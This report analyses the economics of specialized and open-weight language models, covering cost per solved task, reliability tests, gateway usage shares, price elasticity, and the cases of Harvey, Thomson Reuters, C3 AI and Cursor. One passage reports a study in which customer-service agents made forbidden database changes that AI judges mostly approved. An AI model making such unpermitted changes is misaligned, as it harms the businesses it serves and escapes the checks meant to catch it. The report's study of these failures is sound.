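Ergo: $1.41 / 0.654 = $2.16 per solved task

Opus 5.5: $14.10 / 0.853 = $16.53 per solved task

Ergo is still 7.7 times cheaper, but this calculation assumes that the company can discard a failed result at no further cost. Suppose each failure costs K dollars because an engineer has to find the fault and redo the work. The average cost per task is then $1.41 + 0.346·K for Ergo and $14.10 + 0.147·K for Opus. The two are equal when K is about $64, or 38 minutes of work by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. If a failure costs $200, the average task costs about $71 with Ergo and $44 with Opus.

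The company can reduce this problem by trying Ergo first and using Opus only for the tasks that Ergo fails. That would cost $6.29 per task. If Opus can solve everything that Ergo can, the pair would solve 85.3% of the tasks at $7.37 per solved task, less than half the cost of using Opus alone. These figures assume that the company can recognise every failure at no cost, which is realistic only where good automatic tests exist.

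Ergo's disadvantage also depends heavily on the kind of work, as these scores from Amazon show:

| Test | Kind of work | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Coding, public test | 74.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work, public test | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| AI SWE | Coding, Amazon's private test | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding in a terminal, public test | 46.2 | 65.2 |
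| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work, public test | 21.3 | 61.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Very long coding tasks, Amazon's private test | 20.5 | 60.1 |

A customer who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that the cheaper model was at least as good. Amazon considers its private tasks more objective because it kept their data out of training. But outsiders cannot repeat that test, and it may favor Amazon's model, Ergo, which beats the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the private tasks but loses to it on DeepSWE. Still, Amazon had no reason to exaggerate Ergo's 20-point deficit to Opus. The 40-point deficit on very long tasks matters most for agents, because an agent that fails late has already used most of its tokens.

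In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Adam Bien made a much smaller comparison, running one podcast transcript through a system of agents that writes titles, links and a summary. The run cost between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus 5.5. Ergo returned 20 verified links and Opus 32, so each link cost two to three times as much with Opus. Bien thought Opus was worth the higher price because it followed the instructions more closely, but still planned to use Ergo for the next episodes. A single run is weak evidence about averages, but it illustrates that a lower cost can come with a less complete result.

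### Savings without a smaller model

A specialized model can also save money without being smaller. In September 2026, the inference provider Fireworks AI released Ember-1, a derivative of the open-weight Kimi K3. Some Fireworks customers had found K3's long reasoning too expensive for automated coding. Turning down the model's reasoning effort lowered quality too much, so Fireworks trained it further to reason more briefly, using feedback from tasks in mathematics, coding, conversation and tool use. Fireworks AI's *Introducing Ember-1* (2026) reports that the new model uses 40% fewer tokens, with no loss of quality on seven benchmarks or in live tests with two customers.

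Shorter reasoning saves more in agents than in single answers, because an agent rereads its earlier reasoning at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each, it writes 20,000 tokens and rereads 190,000. At K3's list prices, the writing costs 30 cents. The rereading costs another 57 cents at the full input price, or about 6 cents if the provider has stored the earlier text. Cutting the reasoning by 40% reduces all these amounts by 40%.

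Fireworks made these measurements itself, and it sells both Ember-1 and the training service that produced it. Its researchers needed more than 50 training experiments and 200 evaluations, so developing a similar model would be expensive for another company. Fireworks calls Ember-1 a specialized model, but its broad training makes it closer to a general-purpose model that is cheaper to run.

In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) cut costs on a banking benchmark without training a model. Because the same prompt can leave different models open to different failures, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured the cheaper system's success on held-out tasks (ones kept aside for the final test) at three budget settings.

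This approach competes directly with distillation, since both try to match a strong model's performance at a lower price. But when a better model appears, a developer can edit the instructions in an afternoon instead of training again. Prompting also doesn't create a derivative model, so the developer's safety tests still apply to the same parameters, although new instructions and tools can change how the model behaves.

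The 7% figure excludes the developer's time, which may be the largest expense. For the invented company with a monthly bill of $30,000, cutting the bill to 7% would save $27,900 a month, enough to pay for a lot of work on prompts. The email company would save about $112 a month, perhaps an hour or two of a developer's pay. The method also depends on telling successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with the right answers, but a bank would have to build its own checks, and the 7% excludes that work too.

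*Inference-Time Distillation*, by Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, also reduces the cost of agents without fine-tuning, which they criticise for taking days and committing the developer to a fixed design. The method combines dynamic in-context learning, which puts examples suited to the current request into the prompt, with self-consistency cascades, in which a cheap model answers several times and a stronger model takes over if the answers disagree. The examples make every request longer. If four examples of 400 tokens accompany a 400-token email, the prompt is five times as long, and a model at a tenth of the price costs half as much as the large one instead of a tenth. Fine-tuning avoids this repeated expense, so it looks better as volume grows.

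A test at the data company Funnel supports Nambiar's starting point. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes how Funnel randomly assigned new tasks for its data agent to either Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight GLM-5.2. GLM averaged 7.8 seconds per call and Opus 18.1, but GLM made 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer to finish. In one run GLM repeated the same database query 254 times, and in another case it kept calling a tool that could only return a preview of 20 rows. Some of Funnel's saved instructions also referred to tables that did not exist. Opus had worked around most of these faults, so nobody noticed them until the model changed.

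The software around a model can affect cost as much as the choice of model does. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) summarises tests at Berkeley of 21 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The harness hardly changed the success rate but changed the cost by up to a factor of five. An experiment that changes both the model and the harness therefore cannot show how much of the saving came from the model.

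### Models trained for one field

The email company's plan most resembles experiments in which researchers train a small model for one domain. In *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review*, Gattupalli observes that such models can approach the quality of frontier models at a fraction of the cost, but that most of the evidence comes from extracting a single field from a document. The paper's experiment covers a whole process, the review of bills from outside law firms. Gattupalli adds a rank-256 adapter to a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and trains it on 75% legal-billing text and 25% general instructions.

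The comparison with frontier models uses 531 held-out records across nine types of task, or about 59 records per type. With so few records, a score of 80% on one type has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The test can show that a specialist model is broadly competitive, but it could easily miss a five-point weakness on one task. The held-out records are also similar in kind to the training data, so they show little about how the model would perform after a law firm changes its invoice format or a court changes the rules on fees.

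FinRAG-12B, a model for answering banking questions, has the same number of parameters. Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini (*FinRAG-12B*) trained it on only 143 million tokens, using an AI judge to filter the examples. They wanted it to answer well, cite accurately and refuse when it should not answer. Refusal is valuable in a specialized model because customers will eventually ask about something outside its training, and a refusal gives the bank a clear signal to use another model or a person.

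A model that does well on one narrow task can do badly on a related one. In *The Right-Sized Model Portfolio* (2026), which reports the benchmark vendor Fronset's own scores, the small GPT-5.4 Nano gets 9.92 out of 10 for identifying languages and 9.46 for extracting structured data, but only 3.42 for judging whether a set of content is relevant. Larger models are uneven too. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 8.38 for labelling existing groups of documents but 1.02 for discovering themes. For the email company, a good score on finding invoice numbers would be weak evidence that a model can decide which complaints are urgent.

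### Failures that look like successes

DSHR's Blog cites a test in which Bloomberg and Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an invented coffee shop. The two best were Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. Kimi K3 looks like good value on this one task, but a model that does well once may not do well every time.

Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested how consistently models completed 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the tasks on a single try and Kimi K3 completed 57.4%, a gap of nine points. When only tasks completed in all 20 of 20 tries counted, Opus 5 fell to 47.5% and Kimi K3 to 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. An average over single tries can therefore hide most of the difference that a business would notice. Kimi K3 is not a small model, so the result applies more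 to cheaper open-weight models than to small ones.

The same results suggest that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. If every task had a 66.5% chance of success on every try, Opus would complete almost none of them 20 times in a row. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* draws on more than 75,000 trials of business tasks run by Toloka. The company found that a second try gave the same wrong answer and that models from rival developers failed the same tasks in the same way. If this is right, retrying mostly wastes money, and passing a failed task to a larger model will help less often than assumed in the earlier calculation for Ergo and Opus.

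Many failures also go unnoticed. In Guy's experiment, many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the data. In a classification task in Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), Qwen 3.7 Plus failed mostly by giving answers that were too short, which software can detect. Muse Spark 1.3 failed mostly by choosing the wrong class, which looks just like a correct answer. A company that tries the small model first would therefore do better with one whose mistakes are easy to see, even if it makes slightly more of them.

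Asking another AI model to check the work is unreliable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with the correct final state of the database across 2,160 recorded runs of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the correct result in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 runs, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge approved at least 10 of these runs, and a stronger judge approved 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. The email company could use such a rule if its model issued refunds, but not for sorting, because every email goes into some folder and the software accepts a wrong folder as well as the right one.

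## Usage records: which models handle the tokens and the money

Benchmarks can suggest that a cheaper model would be good enough, but only usage records show whether companies switch to it. The best public records come from gateways, services that give developers one connection to models from many labs. A gateway logs the model, the number of tokens and the price of each request. It has no record of requests that a company sends directly to a lab or to models on its own hardware.

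*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data from the OpenRouter gateway with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter serves mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming made up nearly half of its recent use. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but the only widely used models it offered during the study period (July 2023 to June 2025) were OpenAI's.

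### Many models, concentrated use

During 2025, the number of models on OpenRouter grew from 253 to 651, the number of developers making them from 43 to 85, and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90. These are running totals, so they include some models that are no longer available. Of the 651 models, 434 are open-weight.

The ten most-used models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and none of them had existed that February.

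Individual companies concentrated their use even more. By mid-2025, about half of the Azure customers used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most of these companies sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign of experimentation, and the pattern does look more like that than like the systems Belcak and colleagues propose, in which each routine job has its own small model.

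The 2026 journal version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer mentions this finding. Newer records suggest more mixing. The *AI Gateway production index* from Vercel, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. One model could still dominate these workloads, because the count gives a model with 1% of the requests the same weight as one with 90%. Databricks, a data company with a gateway for large businesses, tracks how many providers each customer uses, but it counts every provider the customer has tried since July 20, 2026, however briefly.

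### Cheaper models and a flat average price

To compare prices at equal quality, Demirer and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to 152 models:

ln(price) = a + b·(benchmark score) + c·(open-weight) + other features

The open-weight term is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. Since c is about −2, an open-weight model costs about e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 times as much as a closed model with the same score, or about 87% less. Other versions of the equation give discounts of 85% to 91%.

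Even so, open-weight models handled a minority of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues write that the share stayed below 30%, although their own weekly data show it rising to 45% in August 2025 and falling to 25% in December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the share at about a third in late 2025.

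Demirer and colleagues offer two possible reasons so many customers turned down such a large discount. Benchmark scores may miss differences that matter in practice, or customers may distrust open-weight models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or a lack of support. Guy's test of repeated business tasks supports the first explanation, because Kimi K3 was much less consistent than its single-try score suggested.

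The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, but in 2025 the average price customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers used the lower prices to move to better models. On an index of benchmark scores, the model that handled the median token scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December.

Few customers moved to the highest-scoring models, though. The best available model scored above 0.7 in December, while 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Requirements also differ by task. Models used for programming averaged 0.51 and those used for translation averaged 0.32, and translation customers paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. The requirements for sorting email are probably closer to those for translation than to those for programming.

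This gap persisted into 2026. Tunguz, a venture investor, calculates that the most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of August 10 scored about 23% below the best model available anywhere. They cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

### Price elasticity and the Jevons argument

Lower prices might also increase total spending on inference, if customers respond by using far more tokens. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity, ε, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, then

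tokens = k · price^(−ε)

spending = k · price^(1 − ε)

where k is a constant that sets the scale. A price cut raises spending only if ε is greater than one. With ε at 1.1, halving the price increases use by 114% and spending by 7%. With ε at 0.05, halving it increases use by less than 4% and cuts spending by 48%.

On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one, while Aubakirova and colleagues find one close to zero. The estimates differ because they measure different things. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price changes among providers selling the same model. If one provider cuts its price and its rivals do not, the model's quality stays the same, so any extra use is probably a response to the price.

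Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models. Expensive models tend to be better, and better models attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Suppose a model at $10 per million tokens handles 100 billion tokens and a weaker one at $1 handles 110 billion. The second costs a tenth as much and gets only 10% more use, so the implied elasticity is about 0.04. But use of the $10 model might still rise a lot if its developer halved the price.

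The higher estimate better reflects the effect of a price cut, but it gives little support to the Jevons argument. When one provider cuts its price, some of its new business comes from rivals selling the same model, which doesn't increase total use. The whole market should therefore respond less than a single provider's customers do, which probably puts its elasticity below one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. They could not fully rule out that demand was also affecting prices, and estimates based on day-to-day changes miss products that companies build only after months of low prices.

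Usage may respond more to price over the long run. On Vercel's gateway, token volume doubled between May and July 2026 and spending rose by 74%. New customers and better models contributed to that growth, so the effect of price alone is unclear.

How much of a saving a company keeps also depends on the work. The email company gets 100,000 emails a month whatever a token costs, so its elasticity is close to zero and it keeps nearly all of any saving. A software team can always give its coding agents more to do, so it may spend the saving on more tokens.

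### Open-weight models pass half of Vercel's tokens

The balance between open and closed models changed quickly in 2026, at least on Vercel's gateway. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026) covers the months to June, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) adds July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the December 2025 share and the August figures from Vercel's next edition. The October figure comes from a post by heise online (2026), a German technology news site.

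| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token, relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | under 10% | – | – |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | at least 3 times |
| June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 times |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| October 2026 | over 70% | – | – |

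The last column is calculated from the two before it. In August, closed models accounted for 86% of the spending and 44% of the tokens, and open-weight models for 14% and 56%. Dividing 86/44 by 14/56 shows that closed models cost 7.8 times as much per token on average, which makes an open-weight token about 87% cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found the same percentage, but the match is a coincidence, because they compared models with equal scores, while Vercel's figures cover whatever customers bought.

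Vercel sometimes revises its figures for earlier months. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the April share as 13%, compared with 11% in Vercel's earlier reports, but this difference does not affect the trend.

The average price per token on the gateway rose by almost 20% in May, held steady in June, then fell by 13.6% in July and 23.2% in August. By August it was about 20% below its April level. Vercel calculates that the July price would have been nearly flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so that month's fall came from customers moving to cheaper models. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers had mostly moved to better models.

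Vercel's gateway is a small part of the market. It handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. a16z's *State of AI* puts OpenAI's developer service at about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025, or over 250 trillion a month. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they are probably quicker than most to try a cheap new one. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* also warns against treating this gateway as a measure of market share.

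The open-weight share also rose among larger businesses in Databricks' records, though it was much lower. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports an increase from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks separates open from closed models only among those it hosts itself. If the requests it forwards to outside labs go mostly to closed models, the true open-weight share among its customers is lower than these figures.

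### Token share against dollar share

Open-weight models handled the most tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, but Anthropic accounted for 64% of spending. Token counts favour models that read long inputs or reason at length. Kimi K3 uses about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5, so a customer who switches from K2.5 to K3 raises the open-weight share of tokens without making more requests. Vercel's spending figures value every request at list price, ignoring any discounts that large customers have negotiated.

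Spending is probably a better guide than token counts to where companies do work they consider important. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending in each of three areas where Vercel considers mistakes costly: coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. DeepSeek's gains in July came largely from consumer products such as personal assistants.

Cheap models can still pose risks that matter for oversight. A cheap model in a personal assistant may advise many people who can't check its answers. Cheap models also already do a good deal of agent work. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on the gateway, while Anthropic collected over 80% of the coding revenue.

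### Open-weight models can be large and general

None of these figures measures the use of small or specialized models. Some leading open-weight models are very large. Tunguz lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion total parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. Leading open-weight models are also not always much cheaper than closed ones. At a ratio of nine input tokens to one output token, Tunguz finds that the median leading open-weight model is about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash is about 90% cheaper.

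Vercel's method also excludes most specialized models. For the June and July shares, it counted only the traffic of four labs serving their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. If the email company trained a derivative of Qwen and ran it on rented chips, its emails would add nothing to the open-weight share. The switch would lower the totals for closed models only if the company had previously used those models through the gateway.

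DeepSeek V4 Flash alone processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway in July, or about half of the open-weight total. The rise in open-weight use therefore does not mean that the work is spread over many more models.

Aubakirova and colleagues classed open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters as small, those with 15 to 70 billion as medium and those above 70 billion as large. During the year to November 2025, small models lost share to medium and large ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models. The classes are based on total parameters, so Qwen3-235B counts as large although only 22 billion of its parameters are active. The study also excludes self-hosted models, and companies host small models themselves more often than larger ones, so total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

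The same study found that more than half of the open-weight tokens went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters. Programming came second, at 15–20%. Much of the open-weight use in 2025 was therefore unlike the routine business work cited in the case for small specialized models.

Fast turnover is another sign that most gateway customers use models as their developers released them. In July, models added to Vercel's gateway within the previous six months processed 81% of its tokens. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November, models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data. Few companies would retrain a fine-tuned model every six weeks to keep up.

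Companies can also get a specialized model as a finished product. Kitson describes Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes structured decisions inside other software and doesn't write free text. Almost 13% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway used it within 24 hours of its release, the fastest adoption the gateway had recorded. First-day use is weak evidence of lasting use. But a model like Jev could give the email company a specialist without the company having to train one, and thousands of customers could share a single model that outsiders can test.

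### Fireworks and the volume of customized models

The most direct evidence on specialized models comes from Fireworks, the inference provider whose 95% figure Activant Capital cited. According to Fireworks AI's *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, the company was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, and over 95% of them came from "models specialized on customers' proprietary data and optimized for specific jobs." News reports and commentary disagree about what the 40 trillion refers to, but the announcement clearly uses it for the company's total. A press release from Fireworks AI (2026) also uses it for the whole platform, up from 15 trillion a year earlier.

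Specialized models on Fireworks would then handle at least 38 trillion tokens a day, about as many as Vercel's gateway handles in a month for all models. Vercel's index would include those tokens only if they passed through its gateway.

A later statement is hard to reconcile with this. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks told its first company conference in November that customized models alone received more than 40 trillion tokens a day, over twice as many as in the summer. If they had received 38 trillion in July, the November figure would have been above 76 trillion, which a company would be unlikely to describe as "more than 40". If the November figure was close to 40 trillion, the summer figure was below 20 trillion, less than half of the July total.

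Operator Collective, one of the company's investors, puts the specialized share at 65% in its *OpCo PortCo Profile*. That share of July's total would be 26 trillion tokens a day, and doubling it would give 52 trillion, which fits the November statement better.

Fireworks may have changed its definition between July and November. "Specialized" could include models tuned for speed on one customer's traffic, while "customized" might cover only those with newly trained parameters. Lambert expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day. If customized models received little more than 40 trillion, their share would be less than half. The safest conclusion is that customized models on Fireworks alone handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that their share of its traffic is between just under half or less and 95%.

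Even by the lowest of these figures, specialized models are a substantial business, but the figures give little indication of how many such models there are or how large they are. According to The Next Web's *Fireworks raised $1.5bn on a bet that companies will build AI* (2026), the coding company Cursor once supplied about half of Fireworks' revenue, so a few heavily used models could account for much of the volume. Specialized models also need not be small. Fireworks AI calls Ember-1 "specialized", and it built that model on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

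Fireworks' revenue passed $1 billion a year at about the time it reached 40 trillion tokens a day, or 14,600 trillion a year. That is about 7 cents of revenue per million tokens, roughly a tenth of the 68 cents that American businesses paid on average in early September, according to Ramp's data. The comparison is crude, since the two sets of customers may have quite different mixes of input, output and stored tokens, but it suggests why Fireworks can handle so much traffic and still earn far less than the large labs.

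### The labs' cheaper tiers

Customers can often lower their bills while staying with a closed lab. In July, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on Vercel's gateway. As a result, the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Nano was still more than twice as expensive as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest popular open-weight model. Nano costs about a sixth of the gateway's average price per token, and V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth.

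By September, use of OpenAI's models had split between expensive and cheap ones. From September 4 to 16, its two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, handled 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and accounted for 71% of the spending. The cheaper Luna and Nano handled more than twice as many tokens as the premium models for a ninth of the spending. A premium token therefore cost, on average, at least 18 times as much as a cheap one, a wider gap than the average one between closed and open-weight models.

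Anthropic had no comparably cheap model in July. Its least expensive, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two-thirds of the gateway average. Its customers were economizing too. Nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 reduced their use in August, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, than to any other model. Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, while Anthropic's total share barely changed.

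OpenAI and Anthropic then cut prices in September 2026. In the earlier break-even example, cutting only the general model's price, from $3 to $2 per million tokens, would lengthen the specialized model's payback period from six months to 18. Price cuts also distort dollar shares, because a lab that lowers its list price loses share of spending on Vercel's measure even if its customers send the same number of tokens.

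Some customers, however, have paid more for a newer model. GPT-6 Astra joined Vercel's gateway on September 3 at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and two days later it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI models. A lab can evidently charge low prices for routine work and high prices for its newest models at the same time.

The labs' cheap tiers may themselves be distilled models, since a lab with a frontier model in service already has a teacher. Demirer and colleagues note that both fine-tuned and distilled models are on the market, but they do not estimate either kind's share of traffic. Vercel's index lists Nano, Luna and Haiku with their volumes and prices, but it provides no evidence that they are distilled.

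A lab's own cheap models are easier to oversee than a customer's private derivatives. If OpenAI distils a cheap model from an expensive one, it knows which models the cheap one came from, can test it before release and can withdraw it from every customer at once. When a Fireworks customer trains a model on its own data, no single party has the same knowledge and control.

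## Company cases and surveys: who trains a specialized model and why

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, is one of the customers that have trained a model with Fireworks. It is large enough for inference costs to matter a great deal, with more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*).

### Harvey's margin and its own model

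Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. That means its cost of delivering a dollar of revenue rose from about 50 cents to $1.50. The margin figures came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and Harvey declined to comment on its finances. Customers had begun using Harvey's agents much more after an update in March, and the company says its token use rose twentyfold during the year.

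In August, Harvey released Tenet, a model derived from the open-weight Kimi K3. Bloomberg's sources said margins turned positive again after this launch and "other changes to how it uses AI".

Those other changes may have mattered more than Tenet. Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and describes moving the work into production as a future step. The recovery also didn't require a custom model. To get from minus 50% to just above zero, a company has to cut its costs by a little over a third, which it could do by moving 38% of its spending to any model that costs 90% less.

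Training Kimi K3 for legal work raised the share of tasks it completed but did not make it cheaper to use. In *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work*, Fireworks AI reports that the trained model, Tenet, completed 19.7% of tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, up from 10.8% for the unmodified model. Tenet cost $5.92 per task and the unmodified model cost $5.62, so each completed task cost about $30 instead of $52. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, of which there are about 50 on average. About four in five of Tenet's attempts therefore still had at least one fault for a lawyer to find.

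Even this improvement is uncertain, because Harvey ran its own test of Tenet but took the score for unmodified Kimi K3 from another company, Vals AI, and scores on this benchmark vary widely with the test setup. In an Artificial Analysis test cited on Kimi's website, the unmodified model completed 26.7% of tasks, more than Tenet did in Harvey's test. On a separate test of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3's published score was 58.8%. But Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in the company's own harness (the software around the model), so more than half of the apparent gain came from the harness.

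Tenet is specialized, but it is as large as Kimi K3. Harvey trained a rank-64 adapter on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, using roughly 150 GPUs for two months. An AI judge graded the work, and the training used no customer data.

Harvey has also trained smaller models for narrower jobs. One, based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, learns a law firm's past cases to search them more efficiently, and Harvey reports that it cuts the cost per query by 90%. Harvey built this prototype on invented client files, but wants law firms to have their own specialized models. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) describes a plan to train models on each firm's way of working, with frontier models and human partners available to help. If a tenth of Harvey's customers did this, there would be at least 300 new derivative models, many built on confidential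 work that outsiders could not inspect.

### Thomson Reuters, C3 AI and Cursor

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, began with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that fine-tuning made the models better at the targeted tasks but worse at others. The company then trained a model called Thomson by updating all its parameters, and mixed general material into the training data to protect its other skills.

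*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes a model trained in stages from Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London first adjusted the model's values, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon. The team then continued pretraining Snowdon on professional text, trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finished with reinforcement learning on research tasks. They avoided large-scale distillation because it needs a stronger teacher, which the student usually cannot surpass.

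On the company's own tests, Thomson averaged 78.5%, compared with 73.0% for the original Qwen and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Thomson's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. Safety scores changed a lot between training stages. Adjusting the model's values raised the political neutrality score from 51.5% to 85.3%, but the score for resisting adversarial prompts fell from 95.9% to 78.8% before recovering to 93.4% by the end of training. Thomson Reuters had a team of lawyers working on safety and tested each stage. A company without such a team could easily have deployed the intermediate model.

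The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. To recover that in three years, Thomson would have to save about $1.1 million a month, though much of the research can be reused. In October, Thomson handled only 5–10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for professionals, mostly to review large sets of documents. CoCounsel still used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for other work.

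The company had other aims besides saving money. In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) says customers were asking about depending on another company's design and prices, and about what to do when no supplier planned to build the capability they needed most. The company also wanted citations that would hold up when a lawyer checked them.

C3 AI, a business software company, builds its products with an in-house framework, the Type System, that does not appear in public training data, so general models are not trained on it. According to Lorica, when C3 relied on retrieval alone, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, models passed 11% of its internal coding tests. Giving frontier models agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes. Most of that improvement required no training. C3 trained its own model, Narwhal, because the general models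 still failed too often and responded too slowly. It has trained five generations of the model as better open models appeared.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, wanted a model that was good at programming and fast enough to use interactively. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active), after testing candidates on its own code. It continued pretraining the model mostly on code, added a short stage of supervised examples, then used reinforcement learning in a copy of its product. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, a better grasp of code after the first stages predicted better results from reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning alone would have achieved less.

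Cursor made speed part of the training by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward:

C(x) = ((1 + k·x)^(1−q) − 1) / (k·(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, while k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, but raising it from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly without giving up on long ones.

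| Company | Base model | Further training | Weakness of simpler methods | Main motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Qwen3.5-397B | Values, continued pretraining, preferences, reinforcement learning | LoRA fine-tuning damaged other skills | Control, reliability, cost |
| C3 AI | Open models, updated over five generations | Training on C3-specific work | Retrieval failed most tests, and agents were slow | Quality, speed |
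| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining, supervised examples, reinforcement learning | Weaker grasp of code led to worse reinforcement learning | Coding quality, speed, cost |

Cursor says that serving Composer 2 costs it less than buying access to leading models. The prices of those models include their providers' profit, so this does not establish that Composer 2 itself is more efficient, but it is the right comparison for Cursor's budget.

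Tenet, Thomson and Composer 2 are large models, and none relies mainly on distillation from a frontier model. The closest parallels to the email sorter come from companies that have published less. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that Upwork, a freelance marketplace, sends repetitive tasks such as matching freelancers to jobs to smaller, tuned models and open-ended work to larger ones. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, routes 80% of customer queries through its own models, according to Constantin.

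### Companies that went back to general models

With Tenet, Harvey returned to an approach it had given up the year before. Harvey originally had a custom legal system built with OpenAI, one of its investors. In May 2025, it announced that it would also use models from Anthropic and Google. Harvey explained that, in less than a year, seven general models had overtaken the original system on its own legal benchmark (TechCrunch, 2025). Three of the seven came from companies other than OpenAI.

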